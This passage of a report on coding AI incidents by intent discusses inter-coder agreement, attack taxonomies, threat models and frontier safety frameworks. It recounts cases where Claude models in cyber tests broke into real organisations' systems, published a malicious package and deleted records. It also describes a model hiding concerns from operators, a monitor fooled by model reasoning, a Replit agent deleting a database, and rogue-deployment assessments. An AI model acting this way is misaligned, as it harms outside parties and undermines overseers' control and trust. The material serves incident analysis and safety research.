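| Prompt injection (instructions that manipulate a model) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

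Impersonators were about as likely to want money as votes. The goal behind sexual images made without consent was more often profit than harassment, which suggests that payment companies could help reduce them.

The full table can be used to measure how well a tactic predicts a goal. It has 219 pairings of a tactic with a goal, excluding attacks on AI systems, which were nearly all research. Always guessing "sway opinion", the most common goal, would be right for 66 of them, or 30%. Guessing the most common goal for each tactic would be right for 97, or 44%. Knowing the tactic therefore improves the guesses, but most would still be wrong, even when tested on the same data used to choose them.

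The goals are uncertain, and Marchal and colleagues call them an "educated guess" based on the context in the reports. They also sort goals into adversarial, not inherently adversarial and benevolent, but these categories are hard to apply consistently. Their table lists market manipulation as adversarial, while their text groups it with goals that people may pursue without meaning harm. They class voter suppression as opinion manipulation, so the robocall appears to be "not inherently adversarial", although MIT codes it under malicious actors.

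### Measuring agreement

If intent codes involve this much judgement, users need to know how often two coders would choose the same one. Suppose that two coders independently judge 100 incidents:

| | Second coder: intentional | Second coder: not intentional |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: intentional** | 40 | 15 |
| **First coder: not intentional** | 10 | 35 |

They agree on 75 incidents, so observed agreement, *P*ₒ, is 0.75. But they would have agreed on some incidents even if they had been guessing. The first coder says "intentional" 55% of the time and the second 50%, so by chance they would both say it in 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5% of cases and both say "not intentional" in 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5%. Chance agreement, *P*ₑ, is the sum of these, 0.50. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-coder agreement, is the share of the possible improvement on chance that the coders achieved:

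κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On one common scale, 0.50 is "moderate". Under a stricter convention for a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, researchers can draw firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones from 0.67.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when a label is rare. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, gives an example from 300 records. Two annotators both applied the label "model alignment" to 12 records, only one of them applied it to 7 more, and neither applied it to the other 281. They agreed on 97.7% of records, but kappa was 0.76, because two people who seldom use a label will agree most of the time by chance.

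Poor agreement between coders matters more for some uses than others. In the invented example, one coder counts 55 intentional incidents and the other 50, even though they disagree about a quarter of the records. Their data might be good enough for a rough count, but not for deciding which cases to investigate.

Plain kappa is too harsh for the four grades because it counts a disagreement between "purpose" and "knowledge" as heavily as one between "purpose" and "no fault". Quadratic weighted kappa fixes this by weighting each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. With "no fault" as a fifth level, a one-step disagreement has a sixteenth of the weight of a disagreement between the two ends of the scale. This weighting treats the steps as equally large, which lawyers might dispute.

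### Published figures for intent

There is little published evidence on how well coders agree about intent. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), two coders considered whether the harm was intentional in each of 499 incidents and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. This probably improved the codes, but consensus codes don't show how often the coders initially disagreed.

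The closest figure for human agreement on intent covers a wider set of codes. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children. Two coders classified what had gone wrong in 150 of them, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.67. The codes included malicious use, improper use, technical failures and broken rules. Agreement was among the lowest on the distinction between improper and malicious use. Since that distinction depends largely on intent, agreement on intent was probably below 0.67.

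Language models did well on causal codes in a pilot test, but the result doesn't show how well they code intent. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two expert reviewers on 10 incidents. On the causal codes, every model matched the reviewers' agreed answers more often than the reviewers had matched each other. But this result pools intent with the main cause and the timing. Timing is very easy to code, because about 97% of incidents in the database happened after deployment and anyone who always gives that answer will nearly always be right. If raters agreed on timing every time, on cause 80% of the time and on intent only 60%, the pooled figure would still be 80%. The pilot also used simple percentage agreement for these codes, with no correction for chance.

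In a larger test by Allmendinger and colleagues, their main model reached a kappa of 0.92 against a human coder across the codebook's labels on 100 incidents. A second, smaller model reached 0.88 to 0.90 with the main model on the type of risk. The first rule for close calls on that label is whether a person deliberately used AI to harm. This agreement is encouraging indirect evidence, although the paper gives no separate kappa for the misuse field. Both models are also versions of Claude, so they may share some mistakes.

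A good model can probably now apply a clear definition of intent about as reliably as a trained person, but reliable codes can still be inaccurate. Two coders who both follow the rule that an anonymous fake involved no intention to deceive will agree perfectly, and will often both be wrong. Anyone publishing intent codes should report kappa for intent separately and check a sample of the codes against cases where an investigation later established the actor's aim.

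### Can anyone know what the actor wanted?

The argument for recording intent is that people reveal their aims by what they do, and courts and fraud investigators rely on this every day. Some people would still abandon intent codes altogether because nobody can observe another person's intentions directly. Actors lie, reporters guess, and a hoax can look exactly like a warning.

Much of the evidence of what an actor wanted comes from whom they target. Hoffmann describes trolls who repeatedly flagged TikTok videos by creators from minority groups, because enough reports could trigger automatic removal. The pattern of reports shows an aim that a single report would not. Payment is also evidence, since selling a fake nude suggests a different motive from sending it to the victim's classmates, although one person may do both.

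AI companies can often see more than a journalist can, including a whole series of requests, the times they arrived, payment details and any linked accounts. A request for a polite email from a bank seems innocent, but it looks different if the same account then asks for a copy of the bank's login page and help hiding where the email came from. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse, often describing an aim such as espionage, fraud or covert propaganda. In one case Hoffmann cites, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used ChatGPT for phishing and similar deception against targets in defence, cybersecurity and cryptocurrency.

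This evidence is good, but outsiders usually can't check it, and a company sees only what happens on its own service. The reports also cover accounts that looked suspicious enough to investigate, so they are a poor guide to how common each aim is. Behaviour can mislead as well. A security researcher testing a chatbot may type the same prompts as a criminal, and all 11 prompt injections in Marchal and colleagues' data were research. (Planning against attackers who haven't acted yet means assuming their aims in advance, and an AI system may have aims of its own, which account data about people won't reveal.)

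The sceptics are mostly right that an actor's further purposes are hard to establish. Two years of investigation and litigation did not settle why Kramer ordered the robocall. But their doubts mostly don't apply to immediate aims, which targeting, payment and concealment often make fairly clear. A database can avoid most of the guesswork about motives by recording only the immediate aim and accepting "unknown" as an answer.

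The results still have to include the unknowns. Suppose that 45 of 100 incidents are intentional, 30 are not and 25 are unknown. The true share of intentional incidents is then between 45% and 70%. Dropping the unknowns gives 60%, which is right only if the share is the same among the unknown cases. It may well be higher among them, because people who mean harm have more reason to hide.

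## Planning against an adversary, human or AI

A security team preparing for an attack uses a *threat model*, a description of who might cause harm and with what aim, means and opportunity. A bank's threat model might include a fraudster who wants to pass the telephone voice check, has voice-cloning software, and can find recordings of customers online. The bank can test the check against this kind of fraudster without knowing whether any such person exists.

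### Attacks sorted by objective

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, start with what the attacker is trying to do to the system:

| Objective | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | To stop other people from getting timely, reliable use of the system |
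| Integrity violation | To make the system do its job badly, in a way that suits the attacker |
| Privacy compromise | To extract restricted information, such as training data or details of the model |
| Misuse (generative AI only) | To get around a developer's protections against harmful uses |

These objectives are all immediate aims. A competitor, a blackmailer and a bored teenager who crash the same chatbot have the same objective in this scheme, so classifying the attack doesn't require deciding why each of them did it. The New Hampshire robocall caused a dispute over that kind of question.

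Knowing an attacker's technique isn't enough to identify the objective. NIST's index lists prompt injection under all four attacker objectives, and data poisoning (tampering with the examples a model learns from) under both availability and integrity. A classification based only on technique would therefore group an attempt to steal customer records with an attempt to take a service offline. The index is not entirely consistent, because one of its headings, supply-chain attacks, is a way into a system that could serve any of the four objectives.

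Vassilev and colleagues then sort attacks by the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. One attacker may control part of the training data, while another can only send queries to the finished model. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the system, and a "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing. Full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but defenders use it to test how a system would perform in the worst case.

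MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base run by the American non-profit MITRE, breaks an attack into steps and groups them by the attacker's aim, which it calls a tactic. An attacker typically starts by gathering information about the target and getting access to it, then tries to stay there unnoticed and collect data, and ends by stealing the data or doing damage. ATLAS lists techniques for each tactic. Krawczyk and colleagues consider it better suited to day-to-day defence than most AI security guidance because security teams can feed it directly into the systems they use to share threat information.

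Sorting attacks by step is useful because attackers with very different goals tend to begin in similar ways, so one early defence can work against many of them. The order is only a guide, since attackers skip and repeat steps.

### Intent, capability and opportunity

Knowing what someone wants is a poor basis for a forecast unless one also knows what they can do. The chance that a given person causes a harm on purpose can be written as

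*P*(harm) = *P*(*I*) × *P*(*C* | *I*) × *P*(*O* | *I*, *C*),

where *I* means that the person intends the harm and tries to cause it, *C* that they have the capability, and *O* that nothing stops them. The vertical bar means "given".

Suppose 100 users of an AI service want to break into a company's network. If one in ten has the skill, and one in five of those gets past the defences, two succeed. If a new AI model raises the skilled share to one in two, ten succeed, although nobody's intentions have changed. Safeguards that let through only one skilled attacker in fifty would reduce the number to one.

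The three factors also affect each other. An easy opportunity can tempt someone who had no plan, and a determined person can acquire skills. A team that estimates each factor separately and multiplies the results may therefore be far off.

AI developers can't easily measure how many people intend to do something terrible, so they mostly assume in their safety frameworks that somebody does. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, considers novices with a basic technical background who might try to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures capability by testing whether a model would give these novices meaningful help. If it would, the company commits to having safeguards in place before release to reduce the opportunity for misuse.

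Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework applies similar reasoning to AI systems. Its 2025 versions set levels of reasoning ability at which the company could no longer rule out a model undermining human control. At or above those levels, the framework calls for extra precautions, even without evidence that the model intends to undermine control.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for evidence of what models might attempt. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. It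 expected that limit to weaken substantially within months.

That conclusion depends on voluntary cooperation. Any of the companies could have left the exercise without METR disclosing it, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solid nor central. Even so, separating the three factors is much more useful than giving a single risk rating, because it identifies capability, which has been changing fastest, as the main limit on the risk.

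### Who, if anyone, meant the harm

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided the risks of advanced AI into four areas in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025):

| Area | Who meant the harm | Example | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user | Someone gets an AI system to help attack a power station | Keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them |
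| Misalignment | The AI system, which knows that its developer wouldn't want the harm | A model gives an answer that it knows is false | Better training and oversight, plus monitoring and limits on access |
| Mistakes | Nobody | An agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance | Testing and ordinary safety engineering |
| Structural risks | No single actor | Many people, companies and AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them wouldn't have prevented it | New norms and institutions |

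The rows differ by whether anyone intended the harm and, if so, who, so a blackout could belong in any of them. Shah, Irpan and colleagues classify harms this way because intent largely determines what a developer should do. For example, refusing suspicious requests does not prevent harm from an agent that misreads a maintenance schedule.

They also warn that the areas overlap and don't cover everything. For example, they leave out a developer who intends harm, such as the maker of a "nudify" app, because misuse and misalignment are both defined as going against the developer's wishes. Hoffmann's six mechanisms include harm by design, which covers that developer, but none covers an AI system that knowingly acts against its developer. Coders would have to record such a case as an AI failure, the same category as incorrect facial recognition matches.

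The word "knows" causes most of the difficulty, because a coder who can't tell what a model knew can't separate misalignment from a mistake. A broader definition counts an AI system as misaligned if it pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not want. This partly avoids the problem, because people can see the means a system used. Four incidents from 2026 show how much depends on which definition a coder uses.

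### The Claude incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August.

All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret text. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them with access. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products.

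| Model | Output | Outcome | Aim and stated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A malicious software package on a public repository | 15 outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database | Find the flag; said that the internet it had reached was simulated |
| Internal research model | Commands to outside systems | Broke into one and downloaded files | Find the flag; said that it was in a sealed replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
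| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Commands to a real company's web application | Downloaded user data and deleted records | Find the flag; said that the company was real but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Commands to outside systems | Got administrator access and read one person's personal information | Find the flag, after failing to abandon the task; said that the systems were part of the exercise |

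The output column gives little information about what went wrong, because the same code and commands would have been a reasonable attempt at the exercise in a properly sealed test. An artifact-based classification could record that the outputs were dangerous, but the exercise was meant to produce dangerous outputs.

Sorting by outcome and sorting by aim lead to different priorities. In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic judged the Opus 4.7 case the most serious in impact because the model reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. By September, Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5 because of how the model had dealt with signs that its surroundings were real. It was least worried about the early Opus 4.6, which had accidentally damaged its own target and tried to give up, then tried seven more times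 as a fault in the test software kept the session running.

Anthropic also changed its overall classification of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had said they were in a simulation, and the company largely accepted that they believed this, which would make the harm a mistake in DeepMind's terms. In September it called the behaviour misaligned and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

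### What changed Anthropic's mind

Several experiments on the Mythos 5 run contributed to the new assessment. In one, Anthropic took the results the model had received from outside systems and showed them one at a time, without context, to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's written reasoning had clearly treated only 1% as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the evidence that the systems were real, but during the task it attributed most of that evidence to the simulation.

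Anthropic also restarted the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, the same as before. If it had taken those actions because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made them rarer.

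When Anthropic removed the uncertainty by adding a line stating that a host was live on the public internet, the model never went on to publish the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came last in the context, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

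Anthropic concluded from this that the model showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when that could do harm. The results also fit recklessness well in the Model Penal Code's terms, because the model acknowledged a risk and went ahead. They are evidence against purpose, since the model stopped when told plainly that the target was real.

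Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight, no coordination with other agents, and no goal beyond the assigned task. However, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more often when a follow-up question was presented as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, in 27% of answers compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic thinks the model may hold back such concerns when it communicates with people. The company's tools for interpreting the model's internal activity also picked up possible unspoken doubts, but it considers those readings inconclusive.

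Opus 4.7 behaved differently. More proof that the company was real barely changed how often it acted against the company (69% of reruns before, 67% after), because it already said so. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read pages or data. A direct message from the operator cut the rate to zero. The model's conduct depended on whether it thought it had permission, which it had rarely questioned. When Anthropic asked who had granted permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

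The internal research model shows the risk of judging character from a single event. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped on its own when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic reran that moment many times, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Someone classifying the incident from the original record would have credited the model with restraint it usually didn't show.

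These experiments also directly compared judging a system by what it does with judging it by what it says it is trying to do. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems, an AI model that reviews other models' work for sabotage and extreme recklessness, on the three incidents from July. When the monitor could see Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. The monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because that model had written about the harm. When shown only the actions and results, it flagged nothing, so neither source of evidence would have been enough for both cases.

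Anthropic was assessing its own products, and much of the analysis relies on AI models to grade the answers. The company has given METR wide access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators of such incidents to ask, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

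### Should anyone attribute aims to a model?

Many researchers are wary of this kind of diagnosis. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers read human traits into their animals, relied heavily on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. Summerfield and colleagues see a risk of the same errors in studies of AI and recommend more rigorous methods.

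UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* makes two narrower criticisms. The first is that researchers find alarming behaviour by looking for it, so nobody knows how common it is in ordinary use. The second is that the behaviour often has an innocent explanation, such as confusion. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* supports the second criticism by reporting that when researchers have investigated worrying actions closely, they have mostly found benign causes.

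There is also a practical objection that the diagnosis doesn't matter much for prevention. Writing for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that the OpenAI case was more about containment than about an attacker, and that the same lessons apply to the Claude incidents. Anthropic agrees that isolating its tests from the internet would have prevented all four.

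Containment isn't enough, because people increasingly give agents internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by UK AISI in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access, rather than getting it through a configuration error, and still took unauthorised actions online.

The best argument for attributing aims to a system is that they can predict what it will do in untested situations. If Opus 4.7 attacks a company because it assumes it has permission, a clear prohibition should stop it, and one did. *Model Incrimination* (2026) generalizes this method. It uses a model's reasoning to form hypotheses about the model's motives, then changes the environment to see which hypothesis predicts the response. The paper concluded that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it is disposed towards less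 effort, but could not establish whether the model believed it was going against the user's wishes.

Dispositions can also spread from one kind of task to another. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the AI researcher Owain Evans described training models to write insecure code and finding that they then misbehaved in many unrelated ways. Researchers at Anthropic found the same effect in a set-up more like real training. In Anthropic's September tests, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had trained to cheat on its tasks attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

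The diagnosis of recklessness has a mixed record by this standard. It predicted that Mythos 5 would also overstep in ordinary programming tasks, and the model tried to get past the limits of its test environment in 59% of them. But Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't involved in any of the incidents, did so in 70%, and Mythos 5 was one of the eight models that never attacked the simulated Hugging Face. All these results come from simulations, and a model may recognise that it is in one.

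The critics are right that a record of what one model did once, even with its own explanation attached, is weak evidence of an aim. Rerunning the scenario many times, changing one of the model's beliefs at a time, gives much better evidence. It is arguably better than investigators can usually get about people, since nobody could replay Kramer's decision to order the robocalls under different conditions. But these tests require access to the model and the full record, so an outsider classifying an incident from news reports will usually have to choose between accepting the developer's diagnosis and recording the intent as "unknown".

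### Coding the mechanism instead

Another option is to record how the harm came about, leaving aside the system's aim. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) does this for 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and other autonomous systems. For each event, it records what part the AI played (it acted, it was the target, a person acted on its output, or it only responded to prompting), what triggered the event, and whether anyone suffered real harm. When a source doesn't establish a detail, coders mark it as missing.

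The registry also records how each event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

A plan built only around attackers would miss the 92 safety failures. In one, a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database, although nobody had tricked it and it had been told repeatedly not to change anything. NIST's taxonomy deliberately excludes such failures, and so do some safety tests. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents, and found that every case involved an attacker's planted instruction, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database without being attacked.

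Mechanism codes are easier to support with evidence than codes for a model's aims, but they still depend partly on intent. To record a safety failure, a coder must decide that no adversary supplied the trigger, and "misuse" is one of the registry's eight trigger types. The AI's role is sometimes unclear too. Kumar and colleagues marked that code as debatable in 113 records, but leaving those out only changed the share of agent-caused events with real harm from 33% to 32%.

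Nobody knows how reliable the codes are. A second person checked every record but could see the original labels, so the registry has no figure for inter-coder agreement. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for AI agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

The registry's counts can also mislead about how dangerous autonomy is, because they depend on how events were disclosed. Among events in which a generative AI agent acted, 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents caused real harm, compared with 8% of those involving simple assistants. But most of the assistant records are flaws and demonstrations that researchers reported before anyone was hurt. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the harm rates for the whole registry as though every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure routes, the rates were 45% for fully autonomous systems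 and 42% for assistants.

A coder could record today that the agent acted in the Claude incidents, that outside organisations suffered real harm, and that no adversary triggered the incidents. These codes would have stayed the same between July and September, when Anthropic revised its view of what the models were doing.

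## Testing which classification predicts severity

No published study appears to have tested whether an output's properties or the actor's intent better predicts the severity of harm. Some researchers have come close to testing this, and public data now exists that would allow a rough test. Guessing the answer from that data is risky because common errors in coding and reporting can make intent look far more or far less important than it is.

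### What a fair test needs

The test needs one set of incidents, each with an artifact code, an intent code and a severity score. Comparing deepfakes from one database with frauds from another wouldn't work, because the two databases may collect different kinds of cases.

Whoever scores severity must not see the intent code. A rater who knows that a caller was a fraudster might rate a $5,000 loss as more severe than the same loss from a billing error. Whoever codes intent also shouldn't know the outcome, since people are more likely to look for a culprit after a terrible one. Someone therefore has to split each report in two, so that one coder reads only what the actor did and another reads only what happened to the victims.

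The test also has to separate the two codes, because they overlap. In their study of 499 generative AI incidents, Li and colleagues found that malicious use was the most common cause when the output was an image, audio or video, but not when it was text. Synthetic media could therefore look dangerous only because people so often use it with bad intent. A standard way to deal with this is logistic regression:

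log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*S* + *b*₂*I* + *b*₃*SI*.

Here *p* is the probability that an incident is severe, *S* is 1 for synthetic media and 0 otherwise, and *I* is 1 for intentional harm and 0 otherwise. The *b* values show how much each code matters, alone and in combination. A researcher would fit the model to some of the incidents, then check how well it predicts the severity of the rest using *S* alone, *I* alone, and both.

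### The MIT severity scale

The most promising data is in the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,600 incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model rates each incident for 13 types of harm, on five levels from negligible (which includes no reported harm of that type) to catastrophic. Ten of the types come from CSET's harm framework, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. The tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each rating covers one incident, so the ratings miss harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

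The severity scoring is nearly blind to the intent code. In the version that Mylius described in 2025, the model listed the harms in the same step as it assigned the cause codes. In a separate request, it then rated severity using only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the news reports had been causing errors. Intent could still have affected the severity score, because the model had the full account of the incident when it listed the harms and could have listed more of them if the account described malicious intent. It also had information about the outcome when it coded intent.

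Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. On a five-point scale, an error of that size can turn a moderate harm into a catastrophic one. The tracker's main page, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, warns that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study and that any trends are only indicative. The *Harm Taxonomy* page, however, says that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and cites a forthcoming article. Until that article appears, it is safer to treat the trends as only indicative.

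Some of the tracker's trends look like evidence that intentional harm is more severe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and that systems that generate images, voices or video account for about half of reported incidents. Its older page, *High Severity Multiple Categories*, reports that incidents with moderate or high severity in several harm types almost doubled between 2023 and 2024, and that malicious actors' share of these incidents had grown significantly over five years.

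But malicious actors' share of all incidents has grown too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* puts it at 57% for 2025, compared with 35% for the whole collection, so their share of serious incidents would have risen even if deliberate harm were no worse than any other kind. Counting harm types also favours incidents that fit several categories. A political deepfake can score for malicious content, democracy and civil rights, while a fatal accident might score only for physical harm.

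Testing whether intent predicts severity means comparing the share of intentional incidents that are severe with the share of unintentional incidents that are. The tracker's interactive charts let users filter by both intent and severity, but its written findings don't include this comparison. The tracker also records each system's main purpose, such as generating deepfake video, which could serve as a rough code for the type of output. Anyone could therefore attempt the test today, though the codes haven't been validated.

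### Severity by type of harm

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) is the most elaborate analysis so far of the tracker's severity scores. It covers 1,498 incidents from a June 2026 export. Each incident has 30 scores, because ten types of harm are each rated in three ways: direct, indirect, and inferred from the description. Its purpose was to set priorities without assuming that the steps on the scale are equal, since level 4 is worse than level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

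They began with a measure called AIH, which is higher when more of a harm type's ratings are near the top of the scale. They then borrowed a tool from the study of inequality. A Lorenz curve shows how unequally people share something such as income, a Gini index sums up the inequality in one number, and a Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several quantities at once. In this study, the quantity is the number of incidents at each severity level. One of the indices is

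*R* = (1 / 2*dn*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ √( Σₛ (*a*ᵢₛ − *a*ⱼₛ)² / *ā*ₛ² ),

where *n* is the number of severity levels (5), *d* is the number of ways of rating (3), *a*ᵢₛ is the number of incidents at level *i* when rated in way *s*, and *ā*ₛ is the average number per level.

| Harm type | AIH, direct harm | Concentration index *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 0.370 |
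| Privacy | 0.311 | 0.378 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.391 |
| Differential treatment | 0.305 | 0.387 |
| Democracy | 0.274 | 0.420 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Property | 0.260 | 0.450 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 0.459 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 |

The two columns rank the harms in almost exactly opposite orders because of how the index is calculated. Suppose every incident had a negligible rating for one type of harm. Level 1 would then have five times the average number of incidents, and the other levels would have none. Of the 25 pairs of levels in the double sum, the eight that pair level 1 with another level would each contribute √(3 × 5²) = 8.66, and the rest nothing. The index would be 8 × 8.66 / (2 × 3 × 25) = 0.462.

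Environmental harm ranks first, with a score of 0.461, because hardly any incident in the tracker involved it. An older page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, lists only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage.

Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index doesn't mean greater severity. The index is not a good reason to examine the highest-ranking harms more closely when setting priorities, though they suggest those harms may deserve it. AIH is more useful, although it also counts absent harm as negligible harm. Physical harm scores low mainly because most incidents don't involve any, so the score is a poor guide to how bad physical harm is when it happens.

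Neither measure shows severity by cause. "Malicious content" is a type of harm, so its high score doesn't mean that malicious actors cause the worst incidents. The same export attributes 567 incidents to malicious actors and 314 to system failures and limitations. Giudici and colleagues could have compared the severity of those two groups, but they studied types of harm instead.

### The study of 499 incidents

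Li and colleagues' data have the opposite gap, with detailed causes but no severity scores. They searched the AI Incident Database and a similar public collection, AIAAIC, by hand for incidents in which generative AI was at fault. For each incident they recorded the medium of the output, up to two affected parties, up to two harms, and every cause that applied. The medium works as a simple artifact code, and the "malicious use" label is close to an intent code.

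Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 incidents (40%). Most incidents harmed people who weren't using the AI system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a talk by Li and Bickersteth about the same study, lists counts for each harm, including 108 cases of impersonation or identity theft, 95 of political manipulation and 52 of financial loss, but only nine physical harms, five of them deaths. These counts show which harms people report most, and a single label can cover harms of very different severity. An impersonation might be a tasteless joke or the theft of a company's money.

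Severity did affect the coding in two ways. When an incident had more than two harms, the coders kept the two most severe, based on how many people each could affect and how badly. When a report didn't establish whether harm had occurred, the coders assumed the worst. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as though that had been the wrong decision. Assuming the worst is reasonable for mapping what can go wrong, but a severity test using that rule would give some of its highest severity scores to the incidents with the least evidence.

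Other large collections don't answer the question either. Allmendinger and colleagues labelled the type of risk, who suffered, where the harm arose and which company was involved, but not severity. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, grouped news reports into 54,386 incidents and gave each one an intent code and a risk level from the EU AI Act. They report how common each label is, but not how intent and risk level are related. A legal risk level is also a poor substitute for severity, because it mostly depends on what a system is for, and even a high-risk recruitment tool can make a trivial mistake.

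### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a database has 200 incidents, 40 of them severe, and that all the codes are correct:

| Group | Incidents | Severe | Share severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | 100 | 22 | 22% |
| Everything else | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| Intentional | 100 | 28 | 28% |
| Unintentional | 100 | 12 | 12% |

Synthetic media cases are 1.2 times as likely to be severe as the others (22 / 18). Intent is the better predictor, since intentional cases are 2.3 times as likely to be severe as unintentional ones (28 / 12). A team that could investigate only 100 incidents would find 28 of the 40 severe ones by choosing the intentional cases, 22 by choosing synthetic media, and about 20 by choosing at random. Intent is still a weak guide to any single case, because 72% of the intentional cases aren't severe.

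The small effect of synthetic media could come entirely from intent. Suppose that 60 of the synthetic cases were intentional, compared with 40 of the others, and that only intent affected severity. The expected number of severe cases would be 60 × 0.28 + 40 × 0.12 = 21.6 among the synthetic cases and 40 × 0.28 + 60 × 0.12 = 18.4 among the others. These are almost exactly the numbers in the table, so the regression needs both codes.

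Now suppose that the coders get a fifth of each intent group wrong at random. They move 20 intentional cases, including 5.6 severe ones on average, into the unintentional group. They also move 20 unintentional cases, including 2.4 severe ones, the other way. The groups still have 100 cases each, but the severe cases are now

28 − 5.6 + 2.4 = 24.8 and 12 − 2.4 + 5.6 = 15.2,

and the ratio falls to 24.8 / 15.2 = 1.6. An error rate of a fifth is realistic. When Zhang and colleagues tested five versions of language models, their intent codes matched the experts' labels 71% to 79% of the time.

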